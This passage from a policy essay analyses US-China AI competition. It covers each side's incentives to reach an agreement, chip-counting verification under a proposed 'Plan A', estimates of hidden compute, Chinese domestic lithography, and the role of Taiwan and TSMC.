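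Catch-up also changes who wants an agreement. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might accept Plan A because it fears similar dangers and is currently losing, which would make an enforced tie attractive. By the same reasoning, the United States has little to gain from a tie while it is well ahead. As China gets closer, the United States should become more interested in an agreement and China less so. An agreement may be easiest to reach when the United States no longer expects to win safely and China still doubts that it can win at all.

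Neither government seems close to that point. Three days after the accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected such calls despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. According to Chow, Beijing has denounced American chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains. Chinese academics and executives have proposed an all-Chinese trial line for 7 nm chips by 2030, so they evidently don't expect a settlement to restore their access.

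China supports international institutions for AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart. Supporting a forum is also a much smaller commitment than accepting foreign inspectors in a data centre.

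### Counting chips from two supply chains

Most proposals to limit AI depend on counting chips, because chips are easier to find than ideas. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, and track AI chips to check compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of locating chips. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, if governments let them in. Devices on the chips could instead report their location remotely, but they need more technical development.

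Plan A would control new chips and search for old ones. Only a few companies, such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, can make AI chips, and both countries would send auditors to their factories. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the factories would have to register, and either country could halt the chips. Existing chips would move to licensed data centres that the other country could audit. Inspectors could ignore ordinary computers, because the largest training run spread over scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

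In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, estimates that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. He wants the US and China to be able to undo the build-up if the deal between them collapses. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's new chips, or they could put new data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of starting a world war.

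Some chips would remain hidden. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, quotes the group's estimate that China could secretly divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it prepared for a year. The median estimate, before allowing for detection, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, almost twice Huawei's output in 2026. Astral Codex Ten describes the result as the US being confident about at least 98.5% of China's chips, but the estimate is a share of the world's computing power. If China had a tenth of the world's total, hiding 1.4% of that total would mean hiding 14% of its own computing power.

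Astral Codex Ten reports that a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage under Plan A, but Gan's agreement starts to fail after 18.9 months. Much of this difference arises because Gan's follower cheats with its national research capacity, while Plan A's hidden project has only what inspectors missed. Plan A can therefore last five years only if it keeps the far more numerous declared chips from being turned back to forbidden research. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls the declared chips "dry tinder" because Plan A allows computing power to keep growing, and either country could quickly redirect it if the agreement broke down.

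A Chinese supply chain closed to outsiders would make all of this harder. Outsiders can now use ASML's sales records to set a rough upper limit on how many advanced chips China can make. They would lose that limit if an unknown number of Chinese scanners went to undeclared factories. If China diverted a tenth of its new AI chips in 2040, the hidden chips would equal 0.4% of the world's new computing power in the slow case, 1.1% in the middle case and 2.9% in the fast case. In the fast case, a single year's diversion would exceed the upper end of the estimate for chips hidden at the start, relative to that year's output.

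The best reply is that factories and data centres are hard to hide even if the machines inside are Chinese. An advanced chip factory needs a lot of electricity, ultrapure water and specialized chemicals, and its chips are useless until someone connects thousands of them to power and cooling. An agreement signed in 2029 could also put Chinese toolmakers under inspection before they had many machines to hide. But in the fast case, negotiators would have only about two years to set up such inspections before Chinese scanners entered large-scale use.

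*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses a trade-off between transparency and security in inspections: inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to steal designs or choose targets. It is also much harder to prove that something doesn't exist than that it does. Gan's monitoring cost includes only the resources used, so it leaves out the security risk and the political difficulty of inspection. If China had its own advanced lithography, it might well consider the details too valuable to show to Americans.

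In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that any such system would need as little trust as its supporters hope, because each government would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the people who settle disputes. He also notes that the plan's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. These are good reasons to start building the tools now, but they don't show that verification is impossible. His more serious objection is that inspection can't give a government a reason to stay in the agreement once leadership and relative power have changed. The middle and fast cases would bring such a change in relative power.

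### Taiwan

Taiwan, which China claims, manufactures and packages most of the world's advanced AI chips. Estimates often put its share of the most advanced chips at around 90%. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) counts this dependence on Taiwan as a weakness in the American supply chain.

One common argument is that China's own need for TSMC discourages an attack. Chinese customers provided around a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2025 by buying chips that American rules still allow. Even Huawei's AI chips have relied on TSMC dies. A war that stopped TSMC's factories would hurt Chinese industry too. On this view, export controls are dangerous because they remove a reason for restraint, since a country that cannot buy the best chips loses less if TSMC stops making them.

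Domestic production could increase the temptation further. If a war destroyed part of the foreign supply and left Chinese factories running, China's share of new AI computing power in 2040 would rise:

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 4% | 11% | 29% |
| Half of foreign output lost | 7% | 20% | 44% |
| 90% of foreign output lost | 27% | 56% | 80% |

The last row assumes that production outside Taiwan has hardly grown by 2040, which is unlikely given the factories TSMC is building in Arizona and Japan. It also doesn't account for Chinese factories still needing ASML's parts, Japanese resist and foreign engineers in the slow case. A war would cut off all three, so the gain might never appear. The fast case is more worrying because Chinese factories would be more likely to keep running during a war.

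But chips are only a small part of China's reasons for wanting or avoiding a war. Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, and an invasion could disrupt China's foreign trade, kill many people and perhaps lead to war with the United States. Those risks would remain even if China made all its chips at home. So as long as Chinese leaders see AI as one industry among many, access to TSMC probably does little to deter them from invading, and losing it would probably do little to encourage them. That might change if they came to believe that an American company was months from building an AI that would decide the balance of power. They could then see stopping the supply of chips from Taiwan as their last chance to prevent this, especially if China was still far behind.

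That possibility weakens the simplest argument for keeping China's catch-up slow. A wide American lead allows more time for safety work, but it also gives China more reason to disrupt the race if American leaders announce that they intend to use the lead for permanent dominance. A credible American offer to share the benefits or slow down together would reduce that danger without requiring the United States to give up its lead immediately.

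Taiwan also complicates Plan A. Chinese auditors would help inspect TSMC's factories, which Taiwan's government might see as a threat to its security. If China catches up slowly, nearly all of the world's new AI chips would still come from factories outside China, so the agreement would depend heavily on Taiwan's consent. Faster catch-up would reduce TSMC's share of the chips to be counted, but more would come from factories in China that are harder for outsiders to monitor.
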